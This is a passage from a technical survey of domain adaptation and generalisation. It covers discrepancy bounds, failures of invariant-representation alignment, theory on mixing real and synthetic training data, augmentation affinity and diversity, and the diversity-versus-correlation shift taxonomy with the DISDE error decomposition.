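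A further result from Mansour and colleagues, on the limits of reweighting, favours the closeness view. If the classifiers can pick out a region that holds 30% of the target examples and no source examples, no reweighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.3. Adding generated examples in that region could lower it further.

The other result concerns the trained models. For kernel methods such as support vector machines, which predict from weighted similarities to training examples, Mansour and colleagues compare a model trained on the source with one trained on the target. At any input, the gap between their losses is at most a constant times the square root of the discrepancy, so dividing the discrepancy by four halves this limit. This result is nearer to the claim that closer training data give a better model. It assumes that source and target agree on the correct labels and that the model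 family contains the target's true labelling rule, and it does not cover deep networks.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea with a linear classifier that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen goods and apparel, with apparel as the target. Their estimate of the distance between domains correlated well with the loss from training on one domain and testing on another. This was a favourable case, as they acknowledged, because reviewers praise books and kitchen goods in much the same words, which makes λ small.

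### What an upper limit leaves open

The bound is nearly useless as a numerical prediction. The full theorem also includes a term for the error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled examples in each domain, 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For the review classifier, v was 1,601, and each domain had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their calculations, which they did not present as estimates of the true error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

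The theorem therefore identifies quantities that matter but does not predict the error. A lower limit does not guarantee a lower error, as the cut-off example showed. Reducing the divergence may also fail to lower the limit, because λ can rise at the same time. Measuring λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that someone with enough of that data would not need to adapt a source classifier.

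The best-known methods built on the theorem can fail in this way. They train a network to give source and target inputs the same distribution of embeddings while keeping the source error low, which reduces both measurable quantities. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where such a method achieves both aims but misclassifies every target input.

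Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere, so λ is 0 if the family consists of intervals. Suppose the embedding adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But the label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier that uses this embedding is wrong about exactly one domain at each point, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

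The theorem still holds. The change reduces half the divergence from 1 to 0 but raises the joint error, λ, from 0 to 1. For a classifier with no source error, the upper limit on target error therefore stays at 1.

Alignment also goes wrong when class frequencies differ. Suppose dogs make up half of the source and 90% of the target. If the embeddings of the two domains have the same distribution, a classifier using them will predict "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source will therefore predict "dog" for half of the target images and mislabel at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower limit on this kind of error for two classes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related criticism that a learned representation may predict labels better on the source than on the target. It also shows that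 adaptation is not guaranteed to succeed even if an ideal representation shared by both domains exists.

Some of the same researchers then proposed a fix in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They argued that a network should match embeddings within each class, so that the embeddings of source dogs resemble those of target dogs. If the match is exact, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class, so a worst-class error of 5% would limit the total to 10%.

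Without target labels, nobody can match the classes directly, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source class by its target frequency divided by its source frequency, then align the weighted source with the target. In the example with dogs, the weights are 1.8 for dogs and 0.2 for everything else. The researchers estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix on the source and its predictions on the target. Adding the weighting to three alignment methods improved all three, most when class frequencies differed greatly between source and target.

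The repair corrects for unequal class frequencies, but it does not rule out the example with intervals. In that example, each label covers half of both domains, so the correct weights are all 1 and the domains are already perfectly aligned, but with the classes swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each class has its own region of the embedding space, which is the same in both domains. That is plausible for many image tasks, but confirming it requires labelled target data.

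In a fixed embedding, adding generated images does not move the target images, so it cannot swap the classes in this way. The risk there comes mainly from generated images with wrong labels.

### Mixtures of real and synthetic data

Newer theory deals with synthetic data directly. In *Beyond Real Data* (2026, first released in October 2025), Shidani, Farghly and colleagues asked how much synthetic data to add when the real source data come from the wrong domain and the synthetic data imitate the target imperfectly.

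Their Theorem 5.1 covers kernel regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Let D_S measure how far the rule linking inputs to answers in the source is from the target's rule, and let D_G measure the same for the generator. With ρ synthetic examples for every real one, N real examples and label noise of variance σ², the target error is at most

D_S/ρ² + ρ²D_G + (σ² + D_S + D_G)/(Nρ²).

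Adding synthetic data reduces the harm from the source's wrong rule but increases the harm from the generator's. When N is large, the last term disappears and the limit is lowest at ρ = (D_S/D_G)^(1/4). If the generator's rule is as far off as the source's, the best ratio of synthetic to source data is one to one. If D_G is a sixteenth of D_S, the best ratio is still only two to one.

Theorem 5.2 covers more general models and a change in the data distribution. With α as the synthetic share of the training loss and W as the Wasserstein distance, the expected target error is, up to a constant factor, at most

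r₀ + αξW(G, T) + (1 − α)ξW(S, T) + (1 − α)K.

Here r₀ is the lowest target error any model in the family can reach, ξ is a scaling factor, and K reflects how sensitive the trained model is to individual source examples. K falls as the source set or the synthetic share α grows. In the running example, the synthetic data are 1 away from the target and the source data are 2 away, so the distance terms add up to ξ(2 − α). This is 1.5ξ for an equal mixture and 1.25ξ when three quarters of the data are synthetic. If the synthetic data were 3 away from the target, the sum would be ξ(2 + α), and synthetic data could help only by reducing the term with K.

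Taken literally, the second theorem implies dropping the source data altogether whenever the generator is closer to the target than the source is, because every part of the limit that depends on α then falls as α rises. The first theorem instead gives a best ratio that keeps some of each. The second theorem also requires the synthetic data to be reasonably close to the source, which may not hold when the source is photographs and the target is sketches.

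Shidani and colleagues tested the theory on brain scans by training a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions. Scans from one research company, MIAC, were the source, and scans from another, NeuroRx, were the target. The generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in steps. They added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic images for every real scan image. Some synthetic images went through all 600 denoising steps. They took others 300 steps before the end, when the images were noisier, to put them further from the target. For comparison, they also tried adding real target scans or more source scans.

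Adding the fully denoised synthetic images improved results on the target considerably, but adding the noisy ones could give worse results than adding extra source scans. FID followed the same pattern. The denoised images lowered it about as much as real target scans did, while the noisy images and extra source scans did not lower it and often raised it.

This is close to the experiment needed to test the closeness view, because Shidani and colleagues moved the added images towards or away from the target and compared them at the same ratios. But stopping the generator early also leaves noise in the images, so quality changed along with distance. They tested only four kinds of added data and one target. The generator was also trained on NeuroRx scans, which a domain generalisation method could not use, so the result is better evidence about domain adaptation than about the gain on sketches.

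They recommend using between one and two synthetic images for every real one. The formula behind this advice is sensitive to whether pixel values are normalised. For a test without domain shift, it gave a best ratio of 1.958, close to the observed value of 2, when they computed the variance from raw pixel values, but 0.12 when they used normalised ones.

Theorem 5.2 also assumes that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the model's output (the Lipschitz condition). Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, show that without this condition, a classifier that can detect some trace left by the generator can be right about synthetic images and wrong about real ones, however small the Wasserstein distance between them. They trained such a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with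 inverted labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real ones.

Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce that classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, error on synthetic images and error on real images rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). A small distance therefore seems more informative in practice than the worst case suggests, but this is because of how networks learn, which no distance between datasets measures.

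### Adding domains one at a time

In an older experiment on PACS, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021, *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*) used real domains instead of generated images. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on photographs and tested it on sketches. They then added paintings to the training set, and then cartoons, drawing a random subset at each step to keep the training set the same size. Each time, FID between the training set and the sketches fell and accuracy on sketches rose. The same happened when they used each of the other domains as the target and added the sources in random order.

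Keeping the amount of data fixed rules out more data as the cause of the improvement and removes most of the sample-size bias in FID. Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that accuracy is "entirely explained by the distribution shift between the train and test splits".

That conclusion rests on 12 data points, from four targets with three training sets each, and only three of them have sketches as the target. Every step that lowered FID also added a domain, so the results cannot separate the effect of closeness from that of variety. Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to variety, arguing that a network trained on several domains learns the features they share, and that adding a domain helps however different it is from the target. A better test would be to train on photographs, paintings and cartoons separately and check whether the domain with the lowest FID to sketches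 also gives the highest accuracy on them.

Other results in the same paper contradict the word "entirely". With the same source domains, optimiser and augmentation, accuracy on sketches was 69.2% for AlexNet, 81.0% for ResNet-50 and 87.4% for Inception-ResNet. Accuracy varies by 18 points even though the FID between training and test images is the same for all three, since it does not depend on the classifier being trained. Distance could at most explain differences in accuracy between training sets when the network and training procedure are fixed.

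## The view that variety in the added data matters more than closeness

Sivaprasad and colleagues credited variety for their results, and it could help in two ways. A model that has seen many kinds of image is less likely to meet a completely unfamiliar one. Variety can also break a misleading link between an image feature and a label. Suppose a classifier recognises giraffes by their colour, which fails on black-and-white sketches. Training on blue, green and purple giraffes would discourage it from relying on colour, even though a purple giraffe looks no more like a sketch than an ordinary one.

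If this view is right, added data can help even when it makes the training set less realistic. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), for example, restyling generated images raised their FID but still improved training.

### Affinity and diversity

The same question arose earlier about data augmentation, the random transformation of training images. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image, and mixup, which blends two images into one, can both improve accuracy even though they produce unrealistic images. This doesn't fit the traditional explanation that augmentation works by imitating realistic new examples, as mirroring a photograph does.

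Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, defined separate measures of realism and variety. Let m be a model trained without the augmentation a, let D be held-out source data, and let D′ be the same data after applying a once to every image. If A(m, D) is the accuracy of m on D, then

Affinity(a) = A(m, D′) − A(m, D).

An affinity of zero means that the existing model copes with the transformed images as well as with the originals. The more negative the affinity, the stranger the transformed images are to that model. Diversity is the final training loss of a new model trained with the augmentation,

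Diversity(a) = E[L_train],

on the reasoning that varied data are harder to fit. (It has nothing to do with diversity shift, which concerns features that occur in only one of two distributions.)

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single transformations. Neither affinity nor diversity alone was a good predictor of which augmentations helped. For example, rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees raised test accuracy by more than 2 points despite an affinity below −15 points. The two measures together predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy increased with affinity among augmentations of similar diversity, and generally increased with diversity among those of similar affinity. When the researchers raised the probability of a 60-degree rotation from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, while accuracy peaked at an intermediate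 probability.

The transformations also had to keep changing. When the researchers transformed each image once and reused the result throughout training, accuracy was almost always lower than with no augmentation.

Training loss is an odd measure of variety because it also rises when a transformation ruins the images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that an augmentation designed only to maximise training loss would erase all the information in the images. Affinity may improve the prediction partly because it helps distinguish varied images from ruined ones.

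Both measures use source data, and the test images in this study came from the same distribution as the training images. For a shifted target, affinity can favour the wrong data. In the running example, the classifier with a cut-off of 1.5 correctly classifies 90.8% of source examples, which have mean 0. On correctly labelled synthetic data with mean 1, halfway to the target, its accuracy is 80.9%, so the affinity is −10 points. On synthetic data with mean −1, which is further from the target than the source is, its accuracy is 98.3%, so the affinity is +7.5 points. High affinity means that the current model already classifies the data well, which is undesirable in data meant to prepare it for a new distribution.

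### DivAug and the idea of an optimum

In *DivAug*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) defined variety by how much a classifier's predictions change across transformed copies of the same image. The classifier gives each copy a vector of class probabilities, and the image's Variance Diversity, which can be calculated without labels, is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean. For two copies with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the mean is (0.7, 0.3) and the Variance Diversity is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

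The DivAug paper justifies the measure with a Taylor expansion. The average loss over the copies is roughly the loss at their mean prediction plus a term that grows with the variance of the predictions. Training therefore pushes the model to make similar predictions for all copies, and does so more strongly when the copies are more varied. DivAug makes eight random copies of each image and trains on four whose predictions are far apart.

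DivAug had the lowest affinity, the highest diversity and the highest accuracy (96.9%) of the methods Liu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment, which search for good combinations of transformations, had higher affinity and scored 96.3% and 96.4%. RandAugment, which picks transformations at random, had affinity and diversity between theirs and DivAug's but scored only 96.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest there may be a "sweet spot" between affinity and diversity.

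These figures give little support to that suggestion. As affinity falls and diversity rises, accuracy drops and then rises, which is the opposite of what an optimum in the middle would produce. The best balance might lie near DivAug or beyond it, but unless someone specifies its position in advance, almost any ranking of a few methods would fit the suggestion.

Some of DivAug's advantage comes from training on four copies of each image at once. With a larger network, RandAugment reached 97.3% accuracy, training on four randomly chosen copies reached 97.7%, and DivAug reached 98.1%. About half of DivAug's improvement over RandAugment therefore did not depend on selecting for diversity.

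### Augmentations as extra real data

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, included shifted test sets and converted each augmentation into an equivalent number of real images. They trained models without augmentation on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve f_ref(x) = ax^(−c) + b to accuracy as a function of the number of images x. They fitted another curve, f_aug, to models trained with the augmentation. The number of extra real images that the augmentation is worth is

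f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x.

An augmentation's benefit, measured in extra images, is the number of images plain training would need to match its accuracy, minus the number used. With 48,000 images, random mirroring matched the accuracy of plain training on about 90,000, so it was equivalent to adding 42,000 images, or a multiplier of 1.88. A multiplier below 1 means the augmentation lowered accuracy. CIFAR-10-C, the last test set in the table, contains images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

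| Augmentation of 48,000 images | CINIC-10 (no shift) | CIFAR-10 (slight shift) | CIFAR-10-C (large shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Mirroring and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | Beyond any amount of real data |
| TrivialAugment (random choice from 14 transformations) | 2.12 | 4.78 (extrapolated) | Beyond any amount of real data |

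The last column shows that, according to the fitted curve, no number of additional clean source images would raise accuracy on corrupted images to the level that TrivialAugment gives.

It is less clear that variety explains the benefit. The blur is the same for every image, so it adds almost no variety, but it resembles some of the corruptions in the test set and helps a great deal. Random crops produce many more distinct images but hurt performance. Geiping and colleagues, however, attribute the benefit to broader support, saying that the transformed training data appear to contain the support of CIFAR-10.

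Their rotation experiment is better evidence for variety. They took one CIFAR-10 image from each of the ten classes and rotated each one by random angles to make new training and test sets. The task was to identify which of the ten images had been rotated. They then added mirrored or randomly cropped versions of the training images. No rotation of the original can produce a mirrored or cropped image, so the added images lay outside the support of the test set. Mirroring improved accuracy, and cropping improved it greatly. Cropping also helped when the test set consisted of rotations of other CIFAR-10 images from the same classes.

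This rules out the strictest version of the closeness view, in which added data help only if the target distribution could have produced them, but closeness in an embedding could still matter. The crops shift an image by at most four pixels in each direction, so a network may represent the shifted image almost exactly like the original. Geiping and colleagues did not measure the distance between the two representations.

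They did find another way for variety to help. Random augmentation makes training updates noisier, and the weights of the resulting networks can change more before the loss rises. This property, called flatness, often accompanies good generalisation. On a scale where higher is flatter, training with random mirroring and crops scored 16.3, compared with 11.4 without augmentation and 10.1 with four fixed versions of each image. If the improvement comes from this noise, it depends on how training uses the images, and no distance between datasets would measure it.

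### Deliberately unfamiliar domains

Some domain generalisation methods apply the variety view directly by generating domains unlike any of the sources. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, trained an image generator to minimise

−λ₁(N + V) + λ₂C + λ₃E.

N is the distance between the generated and source images, and V is the distance between the generated domains. Both are optimal transport distances, and both have a minus sign, so the generator maximises them. The other terms preserve the content. C is the error after converting a generated image back to its original domain, and E is the loss of an existing classifier that should still recognise the object. The weights λ set the balance between the terms.

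The full method raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 78.1% on four collections of digits, with each collection used in turn as the target. Translating images between the existing source domains gave only 73.8%, so adding images in familiar styles barely helped. Generating new domains without the terms that preserve content gave 73.9%. On PACS sketches, the full method raised accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%.

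This does not necessarily contradict the closeness view, because the method maximises the distance from the source, and Zhou and colleagues did not report the distance to the target. In the running example, synthetic data with means of 1 and −1 are equally far from the source, but the first is 1 away from the target and the second is 3 away. A generator that moves the data in several directions at once is more likely to produce some data near the target.

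Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of domains matters more than their number. The target was MNIST-M, which places the handwritten digits of MNIST on coloured backgrounds, and the training set was the same size throughout. Plain training on all three other collections (MNIST, computer-generated digits and photographs of house numbers) gave 57.1% accuracy. Leaving out MNIST lowered this to 45.2%. Leaving out the house numbers raised it to 59.1%, although Sivaprasad and colleagues had argued that adding a domain helps however different it is from the target.

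More recent methods get new domains from language models. In *Beyond Finite Data* (2024), a language model lists unfamiliar settings for each class and a text-to-image model draws them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses 512 styles proposed by a model, such as pixel art, with eight images of each. A list that long probably includes sketches or something close to them. These domains may be new to a classifier trained on photographs but not far from its target.

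### Recent tests on generated text and images

The strongest recent evidence for variety comes from text. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had one language model generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, and as many examples of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). From these pools they drew about 300 training sets of fixed sizes but varying diversity, trained a model on each, and tested it on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. Using one generator for each pool kept quality roughly constant.

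Their diversity measure, G-Vendi, uses gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change a model's weights. They compute a gradient for every example with a small fixed model, scale each to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between gradients, divided by the number of examples, then

G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If the gradients fall equally into k unrelated directions, each of the k nonzero eigenvalues is 1/k and the score is k. G-Vendi therefore estimates how many different things a model can learn from the dataset.

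Among sets of 100,000 mathematics problems, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and out-of-distribution performance was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the same formula applied to text embeddings. For language inference, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.84. Sets of 10,000 varied examples often beat sets of 100,000 less varied ones. Diversity mattered less for performance on ordinary test data, which depended mainly on the amount of data.

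The kind of variety mattered too. Jung and colleagues built two datasets of 10,000 examples each, one from many seed problems and few personas (descriptions of imagined people, used to vary a problem's topic and wording), and the other from few seed problems and many personas. The first led to a performance score of 54.8 and the second to 38.2. G-Vendi ranked the datasets in the same order as their scores, but the embedding measure rated the second as more diverse.

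*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varies diversity more directly, by changing how many original school mathematics problems the generator imitates. It also finds that diversity correlates with the performance of the trained models. Some work on diversity measures does not include such a test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, validated their measure mainly by its agreement with other indicators of diversity.

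The evidence from images is more mixed. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests that images from modern generators make poor training data partly because, though realistic, they cover too little of the range of real images. *LoFT* (2025) reports that more diverse generated sets also had higher FIDs, meaning they were further from the real data.

*Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) argues that diversity is crucial to performance, but its own comparison of two earlier methods does not support a simple link between the two. ALIA changed images more than Real Guidance did on all five datasets, yet it was less accurate on four of them, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The paper measures diversity as the average perceptual distance between each image and its altered version. A method that turned every photograph the same shade of purple might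 score well on this measure, so it reflects distance from the source more than variety.

### The reply that variety works by covering the target

Defenders of the closeness view can reply that a varied training set is more likely to include examples similar to the target data. If so, average distances such as FID would not capture this benefit, because they compare whole datasets and a few relevant examples may be enough to help.

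Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this view with image corruptions. They represented each transformation by the average change it causes in a network's embeddings. Their minimal sample distance is the distance from the average test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They compared it with the distance from the average test corruption to the average augmentation, a simple form of MMD.

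If 5% of the augmentations reproduce the test corruption exactly and the rest are all some distance D away, the distance between the averages is 0.95D. That suggests a poor match, but the minimal sample distance is zero. Mintun and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

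They then trained models with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. The rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, while the distance between averages correlated poorly with error. It was not always obvious which resemblance mattered. Overlaying shifted copies of an image helped with motion blur because the result looks blurred, but changing the image's colours did not.

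If coverage explains the benefit, the benefit should shrink on targets that the augmentations do not resemble. Mintun and colleagues built new test sets from corruptions far from the usual ones in their embedding, and augmentation methods designed for robustness did considerably worse on them. Some still beat plain training, so coverage as they measured it may not explain the whole benefit. The rest could come from variety itself, or from similarities that their embedding does not capture.

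## The view that the type of shift decides which methods help

Closeness and variety describe only the inputs, not the labels. On another view, the kind of shift matters more than its size. A target may contain inputs that the source lacks, such as sketches, or it may pair familiar features with different labels. Suppose nearly all the horses in the source stand on grass and nearly all the giraffes on sand, while the target reverses this. Redrawing the source pictures as paintings and cartoons would add variety but leave the horses on grass. Generating horses on sand would weaken the misleading link between animal and background. A method could therefore work well against one kind of shift and do nothing about the other, and a single distance would not show which method to use.

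### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues assume that only some features of an input determine its label. For example, the shape of a written digit determines which digit it is, whatever its colour. They also assume that source and target share the features that determine the label, follow the same labelling rule and have the same class frequencies, so the difficulty comes from the other features.

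Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of a feature z in the source and the target. S is the set of features that occur in only one of the two datasets. T is the set of features that occur in both but have a different link with the label. The two shifts are

D_div = ½∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift, D_div, is total variation restricted to features that occur in only one dataset. Correlation shift, D_cor, adds up the differences in label probabilities for features that occur in both datasets. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two datasets, which gives little weight to features that are rare in either one. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

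For example, let z be the background of a picture. Half the source pictures have grass and half have sand, while half the target pictures have sand and half have snow. Grass and snow each occur in only one dataset, so D_div = ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Suppose also that the animals on sand are 10% horses and 90% giraffes in the source, but 70% horses and 30% giraffes in the target. Then D_cor = ½ × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.3.

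Correlation shift changes only the label associated with the background. A horse on sand is still a horse, so the correct label for each picture stays the same. This makes correlation shift different from concept shift in the complete image.

The two quantities also miss part of covariate shift. If the source is 90% photographs and 10% sketches, and the target is 10% photographs and 90% sketches, the total variation is 0.8. But diversity shift is 0 because both styles occur in both datasets, and correlation shift is also 0 if each style has the same relationship with the labels in both. The bell curves used earlier overlap everywhere, so the diversity shift between them is also 0, although their total variation is 0.68.

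### Estimating the two shifts

Real datasets do not come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues learn the features from a domain classifier.

1. They sample the source and target equally often, with every class equally common, and train a network to tell the two apart. Part of the network turns each image into eight numbers, and the rest predicts the dataset from those numbers and the image's label. The label is necessary because red may be equally common in both datasets and yet go with different digits.
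2. They take the eight numbers as the features and rescale them. They then place a small bell curve on every example and average the curves to estimate the density of each dataset, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. They draw 10,000 points from the density of the pooled data. A point counts towards diversity shift if the source or target density there is below 10⁻¹². It counts towards correlation shift if both densities exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴.
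4. They approximate the two integrals by averaging over these points, dividing each contribution by the pooled density. For correlation shift, they also estimate a density for each class and obtain the label probabilities from Bayes' rule.

A point counts towards neither shift if the lower of its two densities falls between the thresholds.

Ye and colleagues checked the procedure on Colored MNIST, setting the link between colour and label to 0.1 in training and to values from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the target. As the target value fell, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. If these settings are the probability that a colour goes with a given class, and each colour covers half the digits, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates are therefore in the right order, but the first four are too low.

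MMD was 0.01 for the strongest correlation shift, compared with 1.00 when the target digits were blue, a colour absent from training. In principle, MMD can detect a change in which digits are red, because that changes how often each complete image occurs, but the effect in this test was too small to be useful.

Here are the estimates for several standard datasets.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
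|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in different surroundings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the misleading feature) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

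Most of the datasets have mainly one kind of shift, partly by design. Ye and colleagues arranged NICO so that one training set had 400 animals in forests and 10 on snow, while the test set had 10 in forests and 90 on snow. The results are more surprising for datasets that nobody arranged this way. ImageNet-V2 is a second collection of images that looks almost identical to ImageNet, yet its correlation shift is nearly as large as that of Colored MNIST. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons, sketches and similar renditions of ImageNet's classes. Its estimated diversity shift is close to zero, although one would expect it to resemble PACS.

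### Whether methods specialise

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). They used the same tuning procedure as DomainBed but mostly a smaller network. On each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's margin of error, −1 if below and 0 otherwise.

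Three algorithms had a positive total on the diversity group: RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most; SagNet, which makes the network less sensitive to style; and one that reduces the MMD between source domains. Two had a positive total on the correlation group: VREx, which evens out the loss across source domains, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the domain with the highest loss. No algorithm beat ERM on both groups, and ten beat it on neither.

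The main evidence that methods suit one type of shift or the other is that no algorithm succeeded on both groups, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. If three of 15 algorithms succeed on one group and two on the other, and the two outcomes are unrelated, the expected number that succeed on both is 15 × 3/15 × 2/15 = 0.4. An empty overlap is therefore likely even if the type of shift makes no difference.

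The scores also exaggerate small differences. ERM's margin of error on PACS was 0.0, so SagNet gained a point for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. MMD scored +2 on the diversity group, but its average accuracy (69.7%) was below ERM's (70.5%) because it did 4.3 points worse on Terra Incognita. On the correlation group, the positive totals for VREx and GroupDRO came from Colored MNIST alone. VREx's improvement there was large, from 29.9% to 56.3%, but neither method differed from ERM by more than the margin of error on CelebA or NICO.

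Ye and colleagues also used different rules to choose models for the two groups of datasets. They validated on source data for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, but on target data for Colored MNIST and CelebA, because source validation can favour models that exploit a misleading link. The different rules may account for some of the contrast between the groups.

A smaller test on ImageNet-V2 is more persuasive, because its estimated position comes from a shift that nobody designed. Ye and colleagues expected methods that do well under diversity shift to have no advantage there. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL (which aligns the means and covariances of embeddings) 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, although RSC was the best of these on the diversity group. But RSC could simply be worse at classifying ImageNet, and Ye and colleagues did not report its accuracy on held-out source images.

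Ye and colleagues treat the estimates of shift as a guide to which algorithms are more likely to do well. They do not claim that a larger shift makes a task harder.

Tabular data, in which each example is a row of variables, allow a more controlled test. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created diversity shift in 40 regression datasets by removing a connected region from the middle of the data and using it as the target. They searched for regions that made prediction progressively harder, then compared LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth functions of single variables and pairs of variables. The smooth model lost less performance on the removed region, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006).

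A plausible reason is that a smooth curve can bridge a gap in the data, while a decision tree predicts the same value across it. Bridging the gap should help when the inputs are new but the rule connecting them to the outcome stays the same. It would not obviously help if the rule had changed. But Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only diversity shift, so their experiment does not show whether the advantage is specific to that type of shift.

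### Splitting a rise in error into three parts

A large shift may raise a particular model's error only slightly, and the two quantities above do not measure that rise. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose DISDE, a method that divides the rise in a model's error from source to target into parts due to different kinds of shift.

To find out whether the link between inputs and labels has changed, one has to compare the same inputs in both datasets. If the source has no night images, it contains no information about how the model would have done on them before the shift. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared distribution S, concentrated on inputs that are common in both datasets. Its density is proportional to

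p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the source and target densities. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x under the source's labels, and R_Q(x) its average error under the target's labels. If E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over source, target and shared inputs, the rise in error is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first bracketed term is large when the target has more of the familiar inputs that the model already found hard. The second measures the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and labels on shared inputs. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

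In a hypothetical example, a classifier is trained on images that are 60% day and 40% dusk. Its error is 0.05 on day images and 0.10 on dusk images, or 0.07 overall. The target data is 40% dusk and 60% night, and the classifier's error there is 0.20 on dusk images and 0.40 on night images, or 0.32 overall. Only dusk occurs in both datasets, so the shared distribution contains only dusk images.

The error rises from 0.07 on the source's mixture to 0.10 on source dusk images alone, so harder familiar inputs account for 0.03 of the increase. Replacing source dusk images with target dusk images raises it to 0.20, so the changed link accounts for 0.10. Adding the night images raises it to 0.32, so new inputs account for the remaining 0.12.

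In practice, one can estimate the shared distribution with a domain classifier. With equal numbers of examples from each dataset, one weights each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. In this example, a perfectly calibrated classifier would give source day images a weight of 0 and source dusk images a weight of ½, so the weighted source error is 0.10, as required. Other formulas for S are also reasonable, but Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice.

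A gain divides in the same way, because the target error is the source error plus the three parts. The table compares the original classifier with three hypothetical improvements.

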